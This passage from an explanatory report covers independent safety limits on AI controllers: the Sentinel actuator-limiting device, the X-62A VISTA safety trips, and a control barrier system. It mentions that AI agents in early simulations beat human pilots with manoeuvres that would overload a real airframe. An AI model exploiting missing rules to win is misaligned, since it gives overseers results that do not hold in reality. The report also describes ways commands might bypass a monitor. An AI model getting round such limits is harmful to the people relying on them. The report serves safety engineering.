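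The project's founder, Keith Gariepy, is developing a device for this purpose that goes between the controller and the motor. It is called Sentinel and is unrelated to the SENTINEL framework for testing household robots. Gariepy asks for $15,000 to $50,000 on the funding site Manifund and describes industrial manufacturers as later customers, so he has a financial interest in the idea. The designs and software are open source.

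The physical results are modest. In a bench demonstration, an actuator moves freely between 10 and 170 degrees, and the device replaces requests outside that range with the nearest permitted position and logs the change. Gariepy says the device isn't safety-rated. On his page, he reports no outside laboratory tests or adoption, and lists reproduction by partners as a future goal.

The demonstration shows that the device can limit a command, but the motor may not follow the command exactly. An independent encoder to measure the actual movement is planned for a later stage. The contract also gives speed in encoder ticks per second, which can't be compared with ISO's 250 millimetres per second unless the record includes the arm's dimensions and position.

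Gariepy asks whether limits at the actuator matter much compared with errors in perception and planning, and whether unnecessary stops would encourage people to bypass the device. His default is to reduce an excessive command instead of stopping the motor, which should cause fewer interruptions. According to the funding page, cutting the power isn't always safe.

When he posted the proposal on a forum for robot developers, one commenter recommended testing whether commands could reach the motor by another path, and whether the motor stops if the supervising process dies. The commenter also asked for response times under heavy load, and for the violation rate when nobody is attacking or overloading the device. Without that baseline, a reader can't tell how many violations the attacks or overload caused.

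The proposal's main advantage is that an outsider could rerun the tests. Like fixed random seeds, a published record makes a result easier to check but doesn't make the tests more representative. The proposal wouldn't replace functional-safety standards, which already require failure analysis and testing.

### The X-62A test aircraft

The X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, shows how independent limits can let engineers test a learned controller on a dangerous machine. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that AI agents from four organisations flew it in December 2022, with a safety pilot on board. The program manager said the team had no major problems but found some differences from simulation.

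The aircraft has a system of "safety trips" that engineers first proved in the late 1990s. According to The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to the safety pilot. The test school left this system unchanged when it installed the AI. The school's chief test pilot, Bill Gray, called the agents "completely unproven robots", but said no test flight carried more risk than normal flying in an F-16.

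Hobbs and colleagues explain that the experimental controller may use only part of the F-16's normal range of flight, so the safety pilot has room to take over and recover if the controller crosses a boundary. In their planned test, the second aircraft could at first be simulated, so that a mistake by the AI couldn't cause a real collision.

In 2023 the AI flew dogfights against a piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a distance covered in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights.

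That record alone couldn't show that the AI was safe. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, so the flights tested many versions. Even if a single version had flown all 21 flights without a failure, the result would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. Evidence for the safety trips, however, could accumulate across versions of the AI.

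Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that the AI consistently beat human pilots in early simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe. An agent could have won thousands of those fights with manoeuvres that would break a real aircraft. The team added a rule against overloading before the live flights.

In September 2024 the X-62A also tested a control barrier system, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break its limits. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe how the system blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, a level 180-degree turn:

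command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

λ rises towards 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the region from which the turn can keep it safe. The pilot therefore keeps full control far from the limits and gradually loses it near them.

Singletary and colleagues report that the aircraft stayed between its altitude limits and out of forbidden airspace in all 14 test scenarios, flown over five flights. Singletary is chief executive of 3Laws, which develops this kind of technology. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 14 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 19%.

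The aircraft's measured acceleration also exceeded its 4 g limit by a fraction of a g when the pilot pulled hard. The system applied that limit to the commanded acceleration. Singletary and colleagues had modelled the aircraft's response to commands as a simple delay, but the real response was more complicated. They suggest adding a margin to the commanded limit, or using a better model to limit the acceleration itself.
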